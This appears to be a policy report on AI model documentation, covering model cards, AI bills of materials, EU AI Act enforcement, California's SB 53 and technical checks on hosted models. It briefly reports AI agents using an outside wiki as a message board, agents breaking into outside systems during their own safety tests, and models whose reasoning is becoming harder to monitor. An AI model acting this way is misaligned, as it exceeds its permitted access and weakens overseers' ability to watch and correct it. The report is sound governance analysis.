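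Only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models had an acceptable use policy mentioned in their card or licence. About 61% used permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which lets people use a model for almost anything. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained, so popularity doesn't seem to lead developers to write better documentation. Some keywords are very broad, though. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers includes every word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that advertises "multilingual capabilities" would count among the 256 that supposedly address those dangers.

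The proposed safety card is strongest on how other models shaped the new one. The developer names the base model and version, any merging, and any other model that influenced the new one by writing training examples, scoring answers or serving as a pattern to imitate. The developer also ticks what this influence affected, such as reasoning, style or refusals, and estimates the share of training data that came from other models. A downstream company could use these answers to decide what to test. For example, a model that learned its refusals from another company's chatbot may have the same gaps in what it refuses.

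Other fields cover how the developer trained the model to behave safely and what happened when testers tried to misuse it. The developer reports results separately for direct requests, rewordings, role-play, gradual escalation over several messages, and known ways to bypass safeguards. Benchmark scores are optional. Anyone who releases a modified version must update or replace the card and rerun the safety tests after a significant change.

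The card is very long for a volunteer who quantises a model in an evening. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosure often costs a lot and informs nobody, but reply that the readers here are developers, who can use technical detail. That reply deals less well with the burden on the people who fill in the card. A volunteer would probably copy the base model's card, as many do now, or tick "unknown" throughout. A shorter card for derivatives, listing the ancestor, the change and any tests rerun afterwards, would be more likely to be filled in properly.

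They also accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest that three consistent documents would make this harder. I doubt it, since the same developer writes all three. They also suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting platform, which I find more convincing.

Chae and colleagues propose adding an acceptable use policy to Apache 2.0, but a developer that restricts use can lose the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission tolerates proportionate restrictions in areas where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on weapons development would probably be allowed, but a ban on large commercial users would not. Chae and colleagues also note that copyright may not protect model weights, which would weaken any licence that relies on it.

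### Bills of materials for models

A person can learn from a model card that one model descends from another, but finding every descendant of a faulty model requires records that software can search. Software companies have similar records, called bills of materials, which list the components in a program. When researchers find a flaw in a component, a company can search these lists to see which of its products contain it.

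An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the components listed in a software bill of materials. The two main formats are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. SPDX added sections for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024, and CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. SPDX records each link between items as a separate statement, such as that a model was "trained on" or "tested on" a dataset. CycloneDX lists a model's ancestors in a "pedigree" field and can hold a whole model card.

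Below is a shortened CycloneDX record for the hiring company's fine-tuned model, with invented names.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "applicant-ranker",
      "version": "1.2",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "base-73b",
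            "version": "2026-09"
          }
        ],
        "notes": "Fine-tuned, about 5.3e20 FLOP"
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "applications" }]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": [
            "Scores for men and women not compared"
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
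      "bom-ref": "applications",
      "name": "Past job applications, 2019-2025"
    }
  ]
}
```

If the supplier found a serious fault in its September 2026 version, the hiring company could search its records for models built from that version and immediately find the ranker. The record also links the model to its dataset, so a lawyer who learned that the company had kept some applications unlawfully could trace which models were trained on them.

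These formats can hold facts that the EU's Form has no place for. SPDX, for example, has a field for the energy a model uses in operation. But most of the important fields are optional, and some hold very little information. A company can use SPDX to label a model's safety risk "low", and software can read that label, but it gives readers no evidence for the rating.

The record of a model's ancestors also becomes incomplete as soon as one developer leaves the base-model field blank. Hugging Face cards begin with a block of structured data in which developers can name the base model, but Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, found that not all of them do so clearly. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could carry this information forward automatically whenever someone fine-tunes or redistributes a model, and that developers could sign their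 cards cryptographically. A platform can carry the information forward only for changes it can detect, so a model that someone downloads, alters and uploads elsewhere under a new name would still lose the record of its ancestors.

### NIST's zero draft

Shared formats are of limited use if developers disagree about what to record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a "zero draft" of a standard for documenting datasets and models, which is an early text that experts prepare before handing it to a standards body, in this case the International Organization for Standardization. The September 2025 version was still an extended outline, with one template for datasets, another for models, and appendices that add to both.

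Workshops and committees are slow, and AI practice changes quickly. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) propose regularly comparing the draft with the cards developers actually write. They downloaded nearly 1.6 million card files from Hugging Face over 18 days. About 754,000 models, a third of the total, had no card.

The draft's headings were compared with those in three small samples of cards. A card passed if at least one of its headings resembled a heading in the draft, which is a very lenient test. For the model template, 54% of the cards for 39 very popular models passed on one measure of resemblance, compared with 35% of those for 92 more typical models. On a stricter measure, the figures were 44% and 29%.

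They also ranked models by how many of the draft's words their cards used, and compared this with their rank by downloads. The correlation was 0.33 among the typical models, so one ranking accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. It was close to zero among the most popular models. The correlation among typical models doesn't show that better cards attract users, since a well-funded team can afford both a good model and a good card.

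To find updates for the template, Bajcsy and Keyrouz look for words that are common in the cards but rare in the draft. Two such words were "mixed" and "precision", which would lead to a proposed field for mixed precision, a way of training that uses fewer digits for some calculations. People would review each change before it entered the template.

That review is essential because the word counts are unreliable. The list of words from the draft that supposedly never occur in any card includes "which", "available" and "number", which can't be right for more than a million documents. The two most common words in the cards were "information" and "needed". Hugging Face's standard template fills blank entries with "More Information Needed" and offers several kinds of mixed precision as sample answers, so the count probably reflects templates that nobody filled in. A standard updated this way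 could reflect the habits of developers who document nothing.

### Cards that language models write

If developers won't write cards, a language model could draft them from existing files and papers. Toma and colleagues tested two tools on 48 popular models with long English cards, all base models rather than derivatives. The first tool, MCTidy, rearranges an existing card under standard headings. It kept a median of 94% of the information, though in the worst case it lost more than half. It added or misread something in 10% of subsections, most often those on intended users and ethics. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, it inserted broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original.

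The second tool, MCGenie, writes a new card from the model's repository and any associated paper. Its cards scored about 0.9 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the originals. A panel of language models checked the 48 cards and found no factual errors in 26 (54%) and one faulty subsection in most of the others. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and was on the panel, and a subsection counted as wrong only if two models on the panel agreed. The researchers didn't check the panel's results by hand, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

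About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and the source it cited. For OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, MCGenie wrote that the model divides sound into 80 frequency channels and cited the Whisper paper, but the model's configuration file gives 128. The paper describes earlier versions, so the claim had a real citation but was wrong about this model. The same mistake seems even more likely with fine-tuned models, whose only paper may describe a model they were derived from.

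A high similarity score does little to rule this out, because changing 128 to 80 hardly alters the meaning of a long document. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with measures that count shared wording. Mistral Small ranked first on one such measure for dataset cards, largely by copying, but was among the weakest when other language models judged quality.

MetaGAI is a much larger test, with 2,541 sets of a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. Ten language models wrote model cards from the papers alone, and Zhang and colleagues compared these with reference cards drawn from all three sources. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, scored 4.55 out of 5 for card quality but left out 21% of the fields that the reference cards filled. GPT-5 Mini scored 4.28 but left out 78%, which a reader could easily miss if the remaining entries were polished.

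Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness to the source and completeness, but their results show little sign of one, because Qwen's model came first on both. Its lead also deserves some caution because language models wrote the reference cards, Qwen's model selected the evidence for them, and people checked the quality of only a sample of 100.

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. Current ones would probably make fewer errors in reading the files, but they still can't extract information the files don't contain. The entry naming the training datasets was empty for 3 of 48 models in the original cards in Toma and colleagues' study, and for 17 in MCGenie's versions. When the files don't name the datasets, "Insufficient information" is the right answer, and a developer who knows the data could replace it in a few minutes.

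Software could reliably fill in the licence, file formats and number of parameters for the hiring company's ranker. It might also copy the base model's bias test results into the card, where they would look like evidence about the ranker. The company should write the bias entry itself, after rerunning the tests on the modified model.

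## How regulators can demand and test documentation

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a provider's documentation, test the model it describes, require changes and impose fines. It exercises these powers through the AI Office. According to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these are not enough.

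### Requests for information

*Article 91* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request any documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Act's scientific panel, which the Commission says has 60 independent experts, can ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

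These fines give the AI Office a reason to use Article 91 to request a Model Report it already has, if it doubts the report. Signatories of the Code submit these reports without a formal request, so if one turned out to be misleading, the Commission might have to show that the provider had broken one of the Act's other duties. A misleading answer to a formal request is clearly an infringement in itself.

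### Tests of the model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* text allows the Office to evaluate a model if the provider's answers were insufficient to judge compliance, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives. If the 73-billion-parameter model in the earlier example stayed below the systemic-risk threshold, only the first ground would apply, and the Office would have to ask for documents before it could evaluate the model.

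The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can require access to the model through an API, and to the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and its internal state while it runs. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. With the weights, the Office could count the parameters and recompute the hash that the provider entered on the Documentation Form, neither of which it could do with an API alone.

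The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could see the questions and train its next version to answer them well.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. Before doing so, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. The safeguard is sensible, but it can count against the organisations with the most experience of testing these models, because they often gained it by working for providers.

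An evaluation shows what a model can do now, but the Office still depends on documents to learn where the provider bought its data and why managers approved the release.

### Corrective measures and fines

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to require a provider to meet its documentation duties under Article 53 without testing the model first. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would work well for a model on the provider's own servers but badly for one with open weights.

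If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the commitment binding. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep its model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

The European Commission's *Article 101* text sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model and ignoring a measure under Article 93. A company could therefore, in principle, be fined more for hiding a gap in its documentation than for the gap itself.

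The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be at most 50 pages, plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period. If a provider gave a misleading answer in October 2026, the Commission could have until October 2036 to fine it. Signatories must keep the documentation of a model released that autumn for about the same time, so the evidence should still exist.

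### Confidentiality

Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and confidential business information. Companies would hesitate to hand over source code if the AI Office could publish it. Authorities may request only data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the original purpose.

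The deletion rule protects companies, but it may also leave the Office without the earlier copy it needs to detect whether a provider has rewritten old documentation. The Office could keep a hash of each file, which would let it check whether a later copy is identical without storing the content.

Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with it. If the Commission concluded such an arrangement with the United States, the AI Office could tell an American regulator that a company's confidential Model Report contradicts its public one.

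### The first requests, August to November 2026

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August 2026 that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to a report by the news agency AFP in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission didn't name the companies, but Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they are in the US, Europe and Asia.

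The requests had two strands. One concerned copyright and transparency, and went to companies that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The other concerned safety and security. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators
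- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor a model's use after release

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have already checked which rules apply to them, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative.

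According to Euractiv, a company that ignored the first request would get a second one before it risked a fine for not responding. The second request isn't in Articles 91 and 101, so the Commission seems to have chosen to start gently.

The best-known companies may have received fewer formal questions than smaller ones. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and in September the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Informal contact is quicker and probably produces franker conversations, but the penalty for a misleading answer is much less certain than after a formal request.

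The Commission's tone hardened in September after several incidents with AI agents. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and it filed an incident report. Article 55 requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when this one had arrived, so outsiders couldn't judge whether OpenAI had reported in time. On 11 September, Regnier pointed out that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

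*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises further questions that the Commission put to OpenAI and Anthropic in November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

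The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 already gives the AI Office much of the legal power it would need, but a shortage of staff may limit the Office more than the law does. Some months before enforcement began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The safety chapter's chairs had recommended 100.

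### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office doesn't have to find every fault itself. It has three channels through which other people can report one.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| General complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that only the AI Office supervises | No |
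| Whistleblower tool | People with professional ties to a provider | Breaches by model providers and some system providers | Yes, if they wish |

The company with the hiring tool would use the first channel if its supplier refused to provide the information in Annex XII. According to the European Commission's page *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for its complaint. Its unanswered emails to the supplier would be useful evidence. If the complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the company's views before closing the proceedings.

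The company might still decide not to complain. PPC Land notes that the supplier can read the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from complaints for ten years after closing a case. A small company would be accusing, under its own name, the one supplier whose model it depends on.

The public has no equivalent channel for model documentation. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so the illustrator can't use the tool to report a missing or empty summary of training content. This is hard to justify, since the summary exists partly for people like her.

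Whistleblowers could be the most valuable source, because an employee may know that a test described in a Model Report never took place. Contractors, shareholders and board members can also use the European Commission's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Its secure inbox lets the Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the whistleblower is (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Legal protection against retaliation began later, on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, 2025, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). California's SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

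### Penalties in California and New York

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own safety framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each one. New York's attorney general will also bring the cases under that state's RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office gave the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

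These are small sums for the companies. By the earlier estimate, the final training run for a model at the 10^26 threshold costs about $140 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation in California is less than 1% of that. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably deter a large company more than the penalty.

SB 53 also gives the attorney general no power like the one in Article 92. To prove that a developer had misrepresented its model, the state would have to rely on the public version, on insiders, or on evidence from an ordinary investigation or lawsuit. For now, the easiest breaches to find are those visible in companies' publications.

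### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The group based its accusation on a comparison of published documents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires. The company committed to assess each new model for the same four risks as the EU Code, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk. Each tier had its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but did not mention a tier in any of the three system cards.

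OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the new document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. Under the older framework, it had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework doesn't include an assessment for loss of control.

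The comparison shows that the tiers are missing from the cards, but OpenAI may still have assigned them, and its promise to do so doesn't necessarily commit it to publishing them. However, SB 53 also requires OpenAI to summarise the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, and a tier looks very much like a result. This argument for publishing tiers is strong for loss of control but weak for manipulation, which falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

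The Astra card reports many tests of whether the model evades restrictions, so OpenAI could answer that the results are there under other headings. But a reader also needs to know the tier to check whether OpenAI applied the safeguards it promised, because the framework ties each set of safeguards to a tier.

The tiers may be in a document the public can't see. The EU Code also requires tiers, so the AI Office could look for them in OpenAI's confidential Model Reports. California's attorney general could ask OpenAI for its internal assessments. If the state proved three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

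Anyone can repeat this kind of check without access to the model. A researcher lists every promise in a company's framework and looks for evidence of each one in the company's next system card. The method works only if the promises are specific, such as "We will place each model in one of three tiers." A company that gets into trouble over a promise like that may replace it with one that is harder to check, such as "We will consider the risks carefully."

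### Definitions and stopping rules that companies choose

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of companies under SB 53 that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the EU system. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. These decisions are partly value judgements, but in a safety report they look like technical methods, which makes them hard for a regulator to challenge.

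One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct answers in its capability tests. This was the cautious choice, but it still required a judgment about which mistake is worse. Another is OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. More testing could measure precisely how much of the ability to monitor it was lost, but could not settle how much loss is acceptable. The third is that Anthropic could decide for itself both to give the UK's AI Security Institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before release and, a few days later, to commit to embedding outside evaluators in the company.

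A simple calculation shows how much a stopping rule can matter. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of scoring below the company's alarm threshold on any one run of a test. If the company runs the test once, it has a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. If it can run the test up to three times and stop at the first low score, the chance is

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

The score it reports would be genuine in either case. The EU Code's requirement to report all relevant results should reveal the discarded runs, but a reader of a public system card would have no way to know about them.

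Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where such judgements are unavoidable. Providers would record what they decided at each point and on what principle. The Office could then compare providers and question those whose decisions were consistently unusual, without prescribing the right answer.

The idea would make reports easier to compare, and a company that had to state its stopping rule before testing would find it harder to change the rule afterwards. But the Office couldn't tell from the statement alone whether it was true. Companies could also write the same bland principle under every heading. The Office could reduce that risk by starting with a few decisions that clearly change the results, such as how to count refusals and how many times to repeat a test.

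There is a serious case for letting companies write their own standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, warns that early rules may lock in bad policy because AI changes so quickly, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design and disclose their own risk management, while government bodies check their claims. A detailed statutory test from early 2025 would probably have missed some of the problems that appeared in 2026, such as agents breaking into outside systems during their own safety tests.

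Ziosi and colleagues don't think SB 53 is sufficient. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report discloses that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives companies' risk summaries, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. These moves are a reason to read the argument closely, though it is hard to find experts on this subject who have never worked for industry or government.

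The dispute over OpenAI's tiers supports part of their argument. OpenAI wrote a standard more specific than anything in SB 53, and because the law required the company to follow it, critics could check whether it had. But a nonprofit did the checking, and the state has weak tools for verifying compliance. California could also choose the topics that frameworks must cover while keeping its standards flexible. It could adopt something like Martino Lena's taxonomy and require each framework to state how the company counts refusals, when it stops testing and whether it will publish its risk tiers, but let the company decide the answers.

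## How far independent and technical checks can verify the claims

The Midas Project compared OpenAI's documents with each other without needing access to a model. Checking whether a document is accurate takes more work, because it can contain false statements, describe a different model from the one in use, or leave something out. Suppose the hiring company's supplier reports that its model gave men and women the same average score. That could be true and still mislead the company if the supplier has since changed the model, or if it also compared older and younger applicants, got a bad result and didn't report it.

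| Strongest available check | Entries in the documentation | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| From outside | Licence, languages, input limits, refusals, scores on public tests | Reads published pages and sends the model requests |
| With privileged access | A hosted model's parameter count, training compute, energy, data sources, scores without safeguards | Inspects weights, logs, invoices and datasets |
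| Hardware or cryptographic proof | Which weights took a test and what they scored, which weights answered a customer; in research designs, parts of the training run | Verifies a signature or a mathematical proof |
| None at present | That a list of tests, incidents or data sources is complete; that the stated reasons for a decision were the real ones | – |

If a company releases a model's weights, anyone can count its parameters. For hosted models, outsiders can't confirm most of the information in the EU's Model Documentation Form without the company's cooperation or a regulator's order.

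### Rerunning a test through the API

Suppose a model card gives a score of 62% on a 500-question test, or 310 correct answers. Another 500 questions of the same kind would produce a slightly different score. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) ≈ 0.043

or about 4 percentage points either way. The model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anything from 58% to 66%, and a rival that scored 64% isn't clearly better.

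If the questions are public, an outsider can rerun the test with the same prompt, settings and grading method and compare the scores. At $12 per million tokens, 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $6. When the questions are the same, the scores should differ only because of randomness in the model's answers. If the model always answers 400 of the questions the same way and gets each of the other 100 right half the time, two runs should usually agree to within 3 points. With 500 new questions, both scores also contain sampling error, and they could differ by 6 points even if both were reported honestly.

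A rerun that scored 50% on the original questions would therefore show that the card's figure doesn't describe the model behind the API, but not whether the company had lied, used a better prompt or tested another version.

A rerun that scored 62% would support the figure but wouldn't show whether the company had left out other results. Suppose the model's underlying success rate is 59%, and the company wrote ten sets of 500 questions and published only its best result. The best of ten would typically be about 62%, and anyone who reran that set would get roughly the same score. New questions would bring the score back to about 59%, but with 500 questions, a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. A rerun also wouldn't show that the company had tried a different kind of test, perhaps of biological knowledge, and left it out because it disliked the result.

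Both Wan and colleagues and Chae and colleagues found that many published results lack the details needed even for a rerun. The public API also has the company's safeguards switched on, so outsiders can't use it to repeat a test that was run without them.

### Testing which model is behind an API

A customer who uses a hosted model can't see which weights produced the text they receive. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposes collecting answers from two services and testing statistically whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. A host could still evade a simple test by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this kind of cheating and recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the host can't treat them differently.

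Honest hosts differ too. They choose different temperatures (settings for how random the answers are), add their own system prompts and discourage repetition to different degrees. A test that ignores this will accuse honest hosts, and one that allows for it may miss cheats. The company TokenRhythm Technologies proposes a way around the problem in *API-TAIL* (2026). The tester runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model and calculates

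z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

"Surprise" is the total improbability of the words in an answer, as measured by the local copy. The tester then picks the temperature that brings the z-scores as close as possible to zero overall, which removes most of the differences that affect every answer from a host. If the host has substituted another model, some individual answers still look odd after this adjustment. The tester counts the answers with a z-score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than simulated honest hosts would normally produce.

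The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that appeared to be honest. The test used 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and two to eight minutes on one graphics chip (GPU). When a host replaced 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings. It failed completely in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. Even when that substitute supplied a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence against a swap between closely related models, which may be the swap hosts are most tempted to make.

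The method also needs the claimed model's weights. Customers who pay a third party to host an open-weight model can use it, but the hiring company couldn't use it on a supplier that keeps its weights secret. The AI Office can demand the weights, so it could use the method to check whether the model it had examined was the one the public was using.

Model substitution is a real problem among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 services from three resellers that claimed to offer well-known models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Eleven failed an identity check based on their answers to specially chosen prompts, and three more differed markedly from the official versions. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. The identity check is probabilistic,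 and a service that passes could switch models later. Because the study compared the services with the official APIs, it provides no evidence about whether the original companies swap models themselves.

### Noticing when a hosted model changes

Customers can detect that a model has changed without access to its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate from one request to the next, so the method averages them over several requests, compares averages from different times, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In experiments on small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

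Hourly checks of one model cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 approach. The team watched 189 services for over four months. It found nine likely changes across 14 services hosted by Fireworks, or about two per service per year. The main drawback is that only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, report the probabilities.

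Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement. They look for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. Even a tiny change to the model can make a prompt that used to produce both words produce only one. They tested the method on 131 services and reported that it cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

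The customer can't tell from the alarm whether the weights, the system prompt or just the chips changed. The alarm would still be enough for the hiring company, which could rerun its sample applications whenever it went off. Providers don't always notice such changes themselves. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

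### Hashes and signatures

A published hash identifies the exact weights a developer tested. A digital signature also shows who vouches for the file or its model card. Both take almost no time or money.

Hashes and signatures establish a file's identity and origin, but they don't show that claims about the model are true, since a company can sign a false score. Quantising the weights changes the hash completely but may barely affect the model's answers, so a different hash doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour. Customers of a hosted model never receive the file, so a hash alone doesn't help them.

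Hashes would still clear up a common confusion about which version of a model was tested. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the UK's AISI found that the final version of Claude Mythos Preview differed substantially in ability from the early version it had tested first. If every test report and system card gave the hash of the weights tested, readers could see when two results concerned different versions, even if the weights stayed secret.

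### Auditors with access to weights and logs

With the weights, an auditor can run the model without its safeguards and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Logs let the auditor check how the developer trained the model. The most useful records are those written by someone other than the developer. The 73-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needed about 190,000 hardware days, so the cloud company's invoices should show at least that many. If they show half as many, the documentation is wrong. If they show twice as many, the extra days could be failed experiments or undisclosed training, and the auditor would need the developer's own logs to tell which.

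The EU Code provides for outside evaluators to have access to models before and after release. Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's safety chapter requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A signatory is exempt if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model, or if the signatory looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

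Evaluators must get adequate time, information and computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which would be reasonable only if its tests were ready to run. Proper audits take a lot of staff time. If four people spent 20 days on each of the Code's four main risks, auditing one model would take 320 person-days.

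Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are again exempt. Companies can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. They also can't retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow the rules, such as the rule against deliberately disrupting the service. Without the ban on retaliation, a company could close the account of a researcher who found a serious fault.

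The company still chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish. It is unclear whether declining to rehire an evaluator that criticized the company would count as retaliation. "Free" refers only to access, so someone still has to pay the evaluators' salaries.

Privately and publicly funded checks have different weaknesses. In Illinois, developers will hire their own auditors once compulsory audits begin in 2028, so an auditor that asks awkward questions may lose a client. AISI is publicly funded but depends on companies for access to their models, and Anthropic gave it no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. It would be better if developers paid into a common fund and a regulator assigned the auditors, though the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

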